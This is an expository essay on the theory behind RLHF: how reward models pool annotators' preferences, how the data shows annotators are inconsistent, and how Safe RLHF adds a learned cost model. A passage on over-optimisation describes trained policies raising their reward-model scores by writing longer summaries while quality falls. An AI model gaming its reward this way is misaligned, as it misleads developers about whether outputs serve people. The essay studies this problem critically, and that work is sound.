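Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, selected partly for agreeing with them on how to rank answers and on which texts were sensitive. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. In 85 per cent of comparisons, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which also had 175 billion parameters. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples, the figure fell to 71 per cent. The contractors even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3.

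A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data and had taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. The model had therefore learned more than its own annotators' habits. But both groups came from the same suppliers, and neither knew how the customer who wrote the prompt would use the answer. Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the model to a particular set of people, who were paid to follow the researchers' instructions, and that nobody can align one system to everyone's preferences at once.

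The training contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Quite different patterns of disagreement could produce this average. Every pair of answers might split the contractors about 84 to 16, in which case two of them chosen at random would agree about 73 per cent of the time. Or 55 per cent of pairs might split them evenly and the rest not at all, which gives the same figure. A reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 84 per cent of the time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second. The actual reward models predicted the choices of contractors like those they had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy, which is well below the limit in the first case and almost at it in the second. Most comparisons had only one label, to save money, so the training data could not show which case was closer to the truth.

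### A majority that cares a little

Return to answers P and Q. Suppose there are ten annotators, six of whom prefer P by 1 unit of utility, while the other four prefer Q by 5. For now, suppose also that we can compare these units between people. If everyone always picks her favourite, P gets 60 per cent of the labels and scores 0.41 points higher. The average utility of Q, however, is higher by

$$\frac{4\times 5-6\times 1}{10}=1.4.$$

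By this standard, a reward model trained on these labels favours the wrong answer, and with a small $\beta$ the language model will hardly ever give the other one. More labels won't help, because they would only make the estimate of the 60 per cent more precise. Ten annotators who all cared equally would produce the same figure.

Whether Q really is the better answer depends on an old dispute about combining preferences. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and return one complete and transitive ranking for the group. He asked for four things:

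- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers P to Q, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of P and Q depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions.

John Harsanyi reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. These assumptions imply that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. With equal weights, our group should choose Q.

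The assumption that separates them is that one person's unit of utility can be compared with another's. Amartya Sen later proved that without such comparisons, Arrow's impossibility survives even when cardinal utilities replace rankings. Each person's unit is still arbitrary, so we can divide the utilities of the four who prefer Q by five without changing any choice they would make, even among lotteries. Their gaps shrink from 5 to 1, and the total now favours P. To add utilities, we have to say that the original 5 meant five times as much as somebody else's 1. The zeros don't matter, since adding 100 to all of one person's utilities raises the totals for P and Q equally. Harsanyi thought people can compare units and do so all the time. His theorem gives the form of the sum, but the weights have to come from those comparisons.

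Some critics reject Harsanyi's axioms for the group instead. If two patients have equal claims to the only dose of a drug, many people would think it better to toss a coin than simply to hand the dose to either one. Under the independence axiom, the group cannot prefer the coin toss. Peter Diamond made this objection in 1967.

Lambert and colleagues call it a presumption that one model can represent many people, and the case of P and Q supports them. The labels contain no comparison of utilities between people, since an annotator who cares a great deal and one who barely cares each contribute one label. But reinforcement learning never guaranteed that one reward could represent many people, because its theorems start from a reward that somebody has already supplied.

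### The voting rule inside the loss

To see what pooling does if it doesn't add utilities, suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

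A beats each of the other answers in a head-to-head vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But if annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score. At the best fit, the model predicts the same number of wins for each answer as it actually had, so the answer with the most wins overall, here B, scores highest. B scores about 0.3 points more than A, so the model predicts that 58 per cent of annotators will choose B over A, when only 40 per cent do.

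The Borda count, which Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections, ranks options by their average success against all the others. Without C, A would score 0.41 points above B. Adding C reverses their order even though nobody has changed her mind about A or B, so the rule breaks Arrow's third condition.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They call anything that affects a label but is missing from the data "hidden context", such as who the annotator is or which guidelines she followed. Let $u(a,z)$ be the utility of answer $a$ in context $z$. Averaging utility over contexts gives $\mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)]$. Standard preference learning instead ranks answers by

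$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big],$$

where $F_z(u)$ is the share of alternatives with utility below $u$ in that context. For a roughly normal spread of utilities, $F_z$ is an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Once an answer beats 99 per cent of the alternatives for some person, making it ten times as valuable to her can raise its contribution only from 0.99 to 1.

*Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a chatbot that advises students. A low-income minority cares very much about hearing of Pell Grants, which the US government gives to poorer students, but preference learning gives that minority too little weight. As in the case of P and Q, the strength of people's preferences is lost, but here this follows from a theorem about the loss function rather than from an assumption that annotators never waver.

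*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every objective for learning from preferences contains a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers meant to choose one. This seems right, but it doesn't mean that Borda's rule is a bad choice. In the table, 40 per cent of annotators put A last, while everyone puts B first or second, so a committee might well choose B. The stronger complaint is that developers did not choose the rule, and that its result depends on which alternatives happened to be in the dataset. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can write an enormous number of different answers, and it changes while the developers collect data.

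### Two proposed repairs

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates nearly all the standard requirements of voting theory. They answer that developers usually collect at most one label for each pair, so every recorded vote is unanimous. They prove that, with such data, the reward model gives its highest score to the Condorcet winner if there is one. Where a pair has several labels, they recommend replacing the labels with a single one for the majority's choice. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat.

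The first result is about the recorded labels, so it guarantees less than it may seem to. Suppose we ask a different annotator from the table, chosen at random, about each pair. A wins both of its comparisons only 36 per cent of the time, while B wins both of its comparisons 40 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the three labels form a cycle. So the Condorcet winner in the dataset is more likely to be B than A, even though a majority of annotators prefer A. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the dataset reflects the annotators' preferences, and it is hard to see how it could explain the method's success.

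Majority labels do make that connection, provided that enough annotators judge each pair. But a vote of 60 to 40 and a vote of 100 to 0 become the same label, although the Bradley–Terry model uses this difference to space its scores. A rule that always follows the majority must also choose P over Q, however much the other four annotators care. Xiao and colleagues also test RLHF against requirements for a whole distribution of answers, and find that it meets two of them but fails a third, fairness between subgroups.

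The other repair is meant to recover average utility. So far every annotator has always picked her favourite. Suppose instead that each annotator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using her own utilities. The six then choose P 73 per cent of the time, and the four choose Q more than 99 per cent of the time. Q wins 56 per cent of the labels and scores 0.24 points higher. The noise in the choices produces the right ranking, though the gap should be 1.4. If the six preferred P by 2 units instead of 1, the average would still favour Q, by 0.8, but P would win 53 per cent of the labels and score higher.

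Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, prove that fitting one probabilistic model to such a mixed population gives an inconsistent estimate of its average utility, so the error remains however much data we collect. They replace the usual loss with one that counts only whether the model ranks the chosen answer first, not by how much. Under assumptions they call mild, this recovers the right order. In simulations with "digital twins" of people, it reduced the error in the direction of the estimated utilities by nearly 35 per cent and disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 per cent.

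Those figures come from simulated people whose utilities the researchers could know. The assumptions must also exclude cases like P and Q, because when 60 per cent of labels favour P, a loss that counts correct predictions also favours P. The improvement is useful where the majority and the average favour the same option, but otherwise developers need evidence of how much people care, which a better loss function can't supply.

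### When a higher score means a worse answer

Even if all annotators agreed, the reward model would still be an estimate from a limited sample. To test how far a policy can be optimised against such an estimate, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model with different penalty weights, and asked annotators to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the annotators' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their choices. Because people judged the summaries, the experiment avoids Lambert's complaint that measurements of over-optimisation use a second reward model instead, although it covered only one task and used an early version of the reward model.

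The complaint does apply to the better-known study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in 2022. They let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the annotators, trained smaller proxies on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. For reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed

$$d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve rises, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls. Larger proxies did better. A developer who knew $a$ and $b$ could stop at the peak, but estimating them requires the gold score, which for real people means more labelling.

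A reward model's errors matter more under optimisation because training favours outputs that the model overrates. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was biased towards long summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time. This bias is a small inaccuracy when comparing a random pair of summaries, but it makes extra length an easy way for a policy to raise its score during training, and the trained policies did write longer summaries. After the researchers controlled for length, people's preference for the largest model's summaries over the human-written ones dropped by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65 per cent.

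Over-optimisation is good evidence that a guarantee about the score does not extend to what people want, but weaker evidence that preferences are to blame. Stiennon and colleagues also optimised ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. ROUGE does not use annotators' preferences, yet summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. In principle, the formula for $\pi^*$ still gives the best policy for a given reward, but in RLHF the reward is an estimate that becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the data.

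In 2023, Nathan Lambert and Roberto Calandra described a wider problem they called objective mismatch. Developers train the reward model to predict labels, train the policy to raise the reward, and then judge the result by other tests. They assume that success at each stage carries over to the next. InstructGPT is a clear example. When Ouyang and colleagues collected labels to train the reward model, they told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was what the researchers really cared about.

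The models improved greatly despite the mismatch, since the 85 per cent win rate comes from those final evaluations. But the mismatch meant that training could improve the models by its own measure while making them worse by another. Reinforcement learning made them worse than GPT-3 at several standard tests of reading and translation. Raising the KL penalty to a hundred times its usual weight did not fix this. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text reversed most of the decline, so the researchers added a third term to the objective to include that text. They chose its weight, 27.8, by trying a range of values on a smaller model, much as Reynolds and Rynaski had adjusted their regulators.

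## What annotators' answers measure

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often answer without having a preference, and that researchers should check for this before they work on how to combine the answers. If six annotators pick answer P and four pick Q, for example, there may be fewer than ten preferences to combine. The paper analyses two sets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, and draws on behavioural research that goes back to the 1960s.

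### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four categories. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view but has to choose an answer. A constructed preference is formed when the person is asked, from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording may lead to a different answer. A measurement artifact comes from the task, as when an annotator misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the text. A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values, although her view may not be fully settled. The researchers would exclude non-attitudes, treat constructed preferences with caution, repair the task where it produces artifacts, and train on the rest.

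They propose four tests of consistency to tell these apart:

| Test | What the researcher does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Asks the same question again later | A non-attitude |
| Framing | Asks the same question in other words | A constructed preference |
| Order | Swaps the positions of the two answers | Careless answering |
| Cross-item | Asks several questions about one value | No coherent position |

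An annotator can pass all four and still mislead the developers. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may label consistently, and their disagreement about the word will look like a difference in taste.

### Surveys, gambles and a disease

The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, using American election surveys. Interviewers had asked the same people the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the ten in twenty expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. If people had been changing their minds, their answers should have differed more over four years than over two. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the difference was hardly larger over four years.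 Converse concluded that a minority had stable views on this question and that the rest answered more or less at random.

Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same pattern in people who did have views. If each answer is a stable attitude plus a fresh random error, answers two years apart and four years apart will also agree equally often. After allowing for such errors, Achen found that attitudes were much more stable than the answers, and he mostly blamed the questions for the difference.

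In a 1971 study, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles with nearly equal average payoffs, such as a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 (otherwise losing $1) and a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 (otherwise losing $2). Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble. Random error cannot explain this pattern, and no single utility function fits both the choices and the prices. In RLHF, annotators could likewise rank two answers one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when scoring each one.

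In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave two groups of people the same options, described differently. They asked both groups to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. The first group read that one programme would save 200 people, and that the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. The second group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the first. Because both groups faced the same two lotteries, theorists can't accommodate this result by giving up the independence axiom, as they could with Allais's gambles.

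### Repeated ratings in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people, with an emphasis on controversial and value-laden conversations. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants wrote an opening prompt and rated answers from up to four language models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the corresponding score of 1 to 100. They then continued with the model they had rated highest and rated two more of its answers at every turn.

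Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of ratings in which the same person had judged similar material, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They report that 136 of 683 pairs, or 19.9 per cent, were inconsistent. In an appendix, they apply the same similarity threshold to about 44,000 pairs and get 54.9 per cent. Neither figure reliably measures how often annotators contradict themselves. The prompts were identical in all but one of the 136 pairs, but the answers were also identical in only 65. In the other 71, the annotator was scoring two different texts, so part of the gap may reflect her opinion of the difference.

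Ghafouri and colleagues examined more closely the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

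The researchers classified 57 per cent of the 44 inconsistent pairs as non-attitudes. The 44 pairs exclude anyone who gave the same text similar scores twice. The classification also depended on the content. The researchers reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, which helps explain why they classified all 18 pairs with generic content as non-attitudes.

It is also unclear how many of these ratings were made at different times. Some of the prompts are replies from the middle of a conversation, including one that begins "I disagree", which a person is unlikely to have typed twice. PRISM showed participants two answers from the same model at each later turn, and a model can produce the same text twice, so some of the identical answers may have been on screen together. Giving them different scores would still be odd, but it would not be evidence that the annotator's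 opinion changed over time.

Slider scores are also unevenly spaced, a problem that helped persuade Ziegler and colleagues to give up ratings. A PRISM participant who uses the slider imprecisely might still be able to say reliably which of two answers she prefers.

### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built *PluriHarms* to study disagreement about harm. They had a language model write prompts at eleven levels of harmfulness, then selected 150, aiming to take 64 per cent from the middle three levels. Each of 100 participants rated all 150 from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top.

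Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues checked consistency with seven pairs of similar prompts and got 673 pairs of ratings. They count 240 of these, or 35.7 per cent, as inconsistent because the scores differed by at least 15 points. But in four of the seven pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 gaps come from annotators who correctly rated the worse prompt as more harmful.

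The other three pairs are a better test, because one of the researchers had judged that both prompts in each pair asked for the same thing:

| Subject of both prompts | Mean harm, first wording | Mean harm, second wording | Annotators whose scores differed by over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
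| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of annotators changed their scores greatly between the two app prompts, but the changes cancelled out and the average moved by only 1.1 points. Between the two reactor prompts, the average fell by 14.9 points, and one annotator went from 100 to 0. Averaging removes changes that cancel out, but not a shift that is mostly in one direction. However, the reactor prompts may not be quite equivalent. The first asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A reader who knows little about reactors could read the second as a question about efficiency.

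The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points, but its detailed results support smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

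Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the group rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The figure of 18.6 per cent seems to be the sum of the two. The paper gives no result for a randomly chosen half, which would probably also change some verdicts because so many of the prompts are borderline.

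"Inconsistent" also has a different meaning in this analysis. For each harm theme, such as self-harm, the researchers divided the variance of an annotator's ratings by the variance expected from the same number of her ratings drawn at random. A ratio of 1 means that her ratings within a theme vary as much as her ratings in general. Most annotators had ratios below 1.

Suppose one annotator gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm because she considers the whole topic dangerous. Another gives 10 to a question about supporting a friend and 90 to a request for instructions. If their other ratings are alike, the second annotator has the higher ratio, although she may have thought more carefully about each prompt. Rating a whole topic as dangerous could also explain why the more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, since it makes ratings both higher and more uniform. Ghafouri and colleagues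 leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would improve a reward model.

### What averaging can remove

A defender of RLHF can accept much of this and still point out that many comparisons are easy. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Even in PluriHarms, 71 per cent of the ratings on equivalent prompts differed by no more than 15 points.

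Random answers are also fairly harmless in comparisons. Suppose a share $q$ of annotators have no view and choose by tossing a coin, and the others choose A with probability $p$. The observed share for A is then

$$(1-q)\,p+\frac{q}{2}.$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.3, A gets 78 per cent of the labels instead of 90. The gap between the Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.27, but A still scores higher. A developer who knew $q$ could correct for it, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random. But $q$ probably differs between topics. If people answer at random more often on moral questions than on spelling, the uncorrected scores will make moral differences look smaller, and training will give them less weight.

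Ghafouri and colleagues reply that better models of noise do not make their categories redundant. They accept that someone who chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts may have a weak preference for it, and that training on her answers can be reasonable. But they object that the same percentage could come from someone with no view, or from wording that pushes people towards A. If the wording is the cause, more annotators would only make the biased average more precise. Developers can deal with some biases in advance. If people tend to choose the answer on the left, for example, randomising the positions turns this bias into noise that cancels out. But a prompt in a training dataset usually appears in only one wording, so developers cannot average out the effects of wording.

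Labels can also be useful without revealing much about the annotators' values. InstructGPT's developers needed answers that would predict what other people would choose, and contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT's output about as often as those who had. This is good evidence that the labels were informative, but weaker evidence about values, because both groups answered the same kind of question and any framing effect they shared would also have raised the model's win rate.

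Ghafouri and colleagues say that even annotators who pass attention checks give inconsistent answers, so stricter screening may not remove all the contradictions, though carelessness might explain many of them. The cheapest remedy they propose is to show each annotator 5 to 8 per cent of the items again, with at least 20 others in between, and check whether the answers match. For a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a bill of $5,000, which seems worth paying.

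### No preference, or a poor question?

Converse and Achen disagreed about whether people lacked opinions or the survey had failed to measure them. RLHF has the same problem. An annotator who contradicts herself may have a clear view that a better question would recover, but that a vague instruction or an awkward slider has hidden. If she has no view, forcing her to choose produces a label that doesn't reflect a preference, however the question is worded.

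An annotator who is indifferent between two answers may produce similar data by choosing at random, but her choices correctly show that neither is better for her. The editor who could not rank a sad poem against a funny one has firm opinions about both, but a forced choice between them may also vary from day to day. Excluding their labels as non-attitudes would discard the useful information that one finds the answers equally good and the other can't compare them.

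Developers could separate some of these cases by changing the question, such as by letting annotators call a tie or say that they can't tell, as Christiano and colleagues did. If one answer is improved slightly, the indifferent annotator should choose it, but the editor may still be undecided. If clearer instructions make an annotator's answers steadier, the old instructions probably caused the inconsistency. If her answers stay random however carefully the developers ask, that is evidence, but not proof, that she has no preference, because they could always ask in another way.

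An annotator has no existing opinion about a poem that a model wrote a minute ago, so in one sense she constructs every preference on the spot. If she picks the rhymed poem because she has always liked rhyme, her choice still reveals something stable about her. It reveals much less if she picks it because the screen showed it first. A newly made judgement can therefore be good evidence if it comes from considerations she would apply again.

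### Choice, second thoughts and norms

Even a consistent choice might not reveal a preference. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts from choices and treats a preference ordering as a formal description of them. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that people also choose for other reasons, such as duty or consideration for others. An InstructGPT contractor who followed her instructions to put helpfulness first might have picked an answer she would not have wanted herself.

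Economists can reply by describing the options more fully. Suppose a guest wants an apple but politely leaves the last one in the bowl, though she would have taken one if there had been two. Her choices look inconsistent until we distinguish "taking an apple" from "taking the last apple", after which an ordinary utility function fits them. This reply works only if we know why she chose as she did. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that, for this reason, nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or norms. The tests by Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate his point. Harm ratings of 100 for one reactor prompt and 0 for the other are contradictory only if the prompts ask for the same thing, and we can't tell from the ratings whether they do.

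The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Against Parsimony* (1984) that people also have preferences about their preferences. A student may choose the chatbot reply that praises her essay while wishing that she cared more about criticism. A reward model trained on her choices would learn to reward praise. Lambert associates Hirschman with a minority of economists who think that this makes preferences too difficult to measure. Developers could also ask the student which reply she would choose on reflection. That would help, but it isn't obvious that such second answers should always take priority, because a person's wish to prefer difficult poetry, for example, may just be snobbery. *“Good and Bad” (not “Good or Bad”)* (2016) reports experimental evidence that preferences change under reflection, and that market society can change them for better or worse.

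In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue for giving preferences a smaller role. People derive preferences from reasons and values, they argue, and a ranking alone omits those reasons. A single reward can still work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or solving maths homework, where people are willing to trade quality against cost or correctness against length. For a general assistant, they propose aligning it with the norms of its role, which everyone affected should negotiate and agree on. For example, a good assistant would help someone think through a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best for her.

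They also think that RLHF already works partly in this way. Developers ask contractors whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, and the contractors judge it by that standard instead of saying what they would like for themselves. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, that does not settle whether the chatbot should do it. This interpretation explains practices that would be strange in a survey of tastes. Researchers checked annotators' work on the Reddit summaries against their own judgements, and OpenAI selected contractors for InstructGPT partly because they agreed with its researchers.

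Norms do not remove the measurement problem, however. Participants in PluriHarms judged harm rather than stating what they wanted to read, and their answers still varied with the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that people would also endorse "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" at different rates. Many norms of assistance also refer to preferences, since an assistant can hardly help someone choose a present without learning what the recipient likes. Tan and colleagues accept this, but distinguish learning a user's preferences from learning how to help her given those preferences.

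When annotators apply a norm, their answers can be wrong. A nuclear engineer could correct the person who rated a request to disable a reactor's safety systems as harmless, and developers might reasonably prefer the engineer's label to the average of a hundred others. But an expert could correct an annotator who likes the rhymed goldfish poem better only if the developers had first decided what the poem was for.

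## Safe RLHF: a cost model beside the reward model

When InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to a dangerous request, they had to weigh helpfulness against harm, and their rankings did not show how they had done it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asked annotators to judge the two separately. It trained a reward model on the judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on the judgements of harm, so the cost function was learned from annotators instead of written by an engineer. It then trained a language model to raise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

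### Two rankings and a label

The Peking University researchers worked with 70 annotators, selected from about 200 candidates. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In one example, the prompt asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other complies in detail. Annotators can record that the second answer is more helpful and that the first is less harmful.

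Annotators agreed with one another on 69.0 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.5 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons, but on 61.7 per cent when asked for a single overall preference. Some of the disagreement in ordinary RLHF may therefore come from annotators who see the same merits and faults in two answers but weigh them differently. Most of the disagreement remained, however, when the questions were asked separately. Separating them also meant that the developers, rather than the annotators, had to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for helpfulness.

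### How a label fixes the zero

Comparisons of harm can't show where harm begins. If an annotator finds one answer more harmful than another, both may be dangerous or both may be fine. This is the problem of the missing zero again, and Dai and colleagues solved it with the safety labels. For a prompt $x$, let $y_w$ be the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The cost model $C$ then has the loss

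$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big).$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Dai and colleagues interpret the other two as comparisons with an imaginary answer whose cost is 0, exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful. The real answer counts as worse than the imaginary one if it is labelled harmful and better if it is labelled safe.

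Suppose an annotator labels one answer harmful and the other safe. Costs of 3 for the harmful answer and 1 for the safe one give a comparison loss of 0.13, and so do costs of 1 and −1, because the gap is 2 in both cases. Adding the label terms brings the total loss to 1.49 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second. Training therefore pushes the cost model to place zero between the costs of the harmful and safe answers, for every prompt with such a pair.

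The cost model's zero point still depends on the instructions given to annotators. One of the 14 categories is "controversial topics, politics", so a fair account of a divisive election might count as a risk. With a shorter list of categories, the boundary would have been elsewhere.

Even with the labels, the cost, like other Bradley–Terry scores, reflects agreement among annotators rather than how bad an answer is. A cost of 2.2 means that a predicted 90 per cent of annotators would label the answer harmful, and a cost of 5 means 99 per cent, so an insult and instructions for a poison could have similar costs.

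### A limit and an adjustable price

Dai and colleagues first stated their goal as the highest average reward for which every answer has a cost of at most 0. They considered this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C=\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\leq 0.$$

The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit is. It was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, so the average cost then had to be −3 or less. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the limit into a price $\lambda$ on cost:

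$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\lambda\geq 0}\ \big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]+\lambda J_C\big].$$

Training alternates between improving the language model at the current price and adjusting the price by the rule

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. If $\lambda$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, the price rises to 1.08. If the average is 2 below the limit, the price falls to 0.92. A KL penalty still restrains the model, as in ordinary RLHF.

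The researchers began with Alpaca-7B, a small open model trained to follow instructions, and ran the whole procedure three times to produce Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. From the second round onwards, they also attacked the latest model with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and added the successful attacks to the training prompts. Annotators labelled 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, against 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's. They also rated Beaver-v3 more helpful by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89 per cent of comparisons, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse.

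This is a large improvement, but the researchers wrote many of the evaluation prompts, took others from their own attacks, and used annotators who worked for them to judge the results. The figures are therefore good evidence that the model learned this team's standard of harm, but weaker evidence that it meets anyone else's.

Three rounds of new data would probably have helped any method, so a more informative test compares Safe RLHF's adjustable weight on cost with fixed weights. Dai and colleagues trained models to maximise reward minus $\nu$ times cost, with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 5 or more came at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less at the expense of harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. This is a little surprising, since a well-chosen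 fixed weight can often lead to the same policy as a limit on cost.

### Three policies

Suppose a developer can choose between three policies:

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Value at $\lambda=0.5$ | Value at $\lambda=1$ | Value at $\lambda=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | **4.5** | 4 | 3.5 |
| B | 4 | −0.5 | 4.25 | **4.5** | 4.75 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 3 | 4 | **5** |

A limit of 0 on cost excludes A, and B has a higher reward than C, so the developer picks B. She would also pick B if she treated cost as a negative reward and maximised reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, for any $\lambda$ between 2/3 and 4/3. B beats A when $4+0.5\lambda>5-\lambda$, which means $\lambda>2/3$, and it beats C when $4+0.5\lambda>2+2\lambda$, which means $\lambda<4/3$.

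However, a limit of zero depends only on where the cost scale has its zero, while a price depends only on the size of the scale's unit. If we add 1 to every cost, B no longer meets the limit and the developer has to choose C, but a price of 1 still selects B. If we double every cost instead, the limit still selects B, but a price of 1 now selects C. Dai and colleagues used a limit, so they needed labels to set the zero, as well as comparisons.

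There may also be no suitable value of $\lambda$. If A's reward were 7 instead of 5, $\lambda$ would have to be above 2 for B to beat A and below 4/3 for B to beat C. No value can meet both conditions, but the limit would still select B.

If the developer can mix policies instead of choosing only one, she can do better than B by using A a third of the time and B otherwise. The average cost is then $\tfrac13\times1+\tfrac23\times(-0.5)=0$, which meets the limit, and the average reward is $\tfrac13\times5+\tfrac23\times4=4.33$. If every answer from A has a cost of 1, a third of the answers are harmful, and the safe answers offset their cost in the average.

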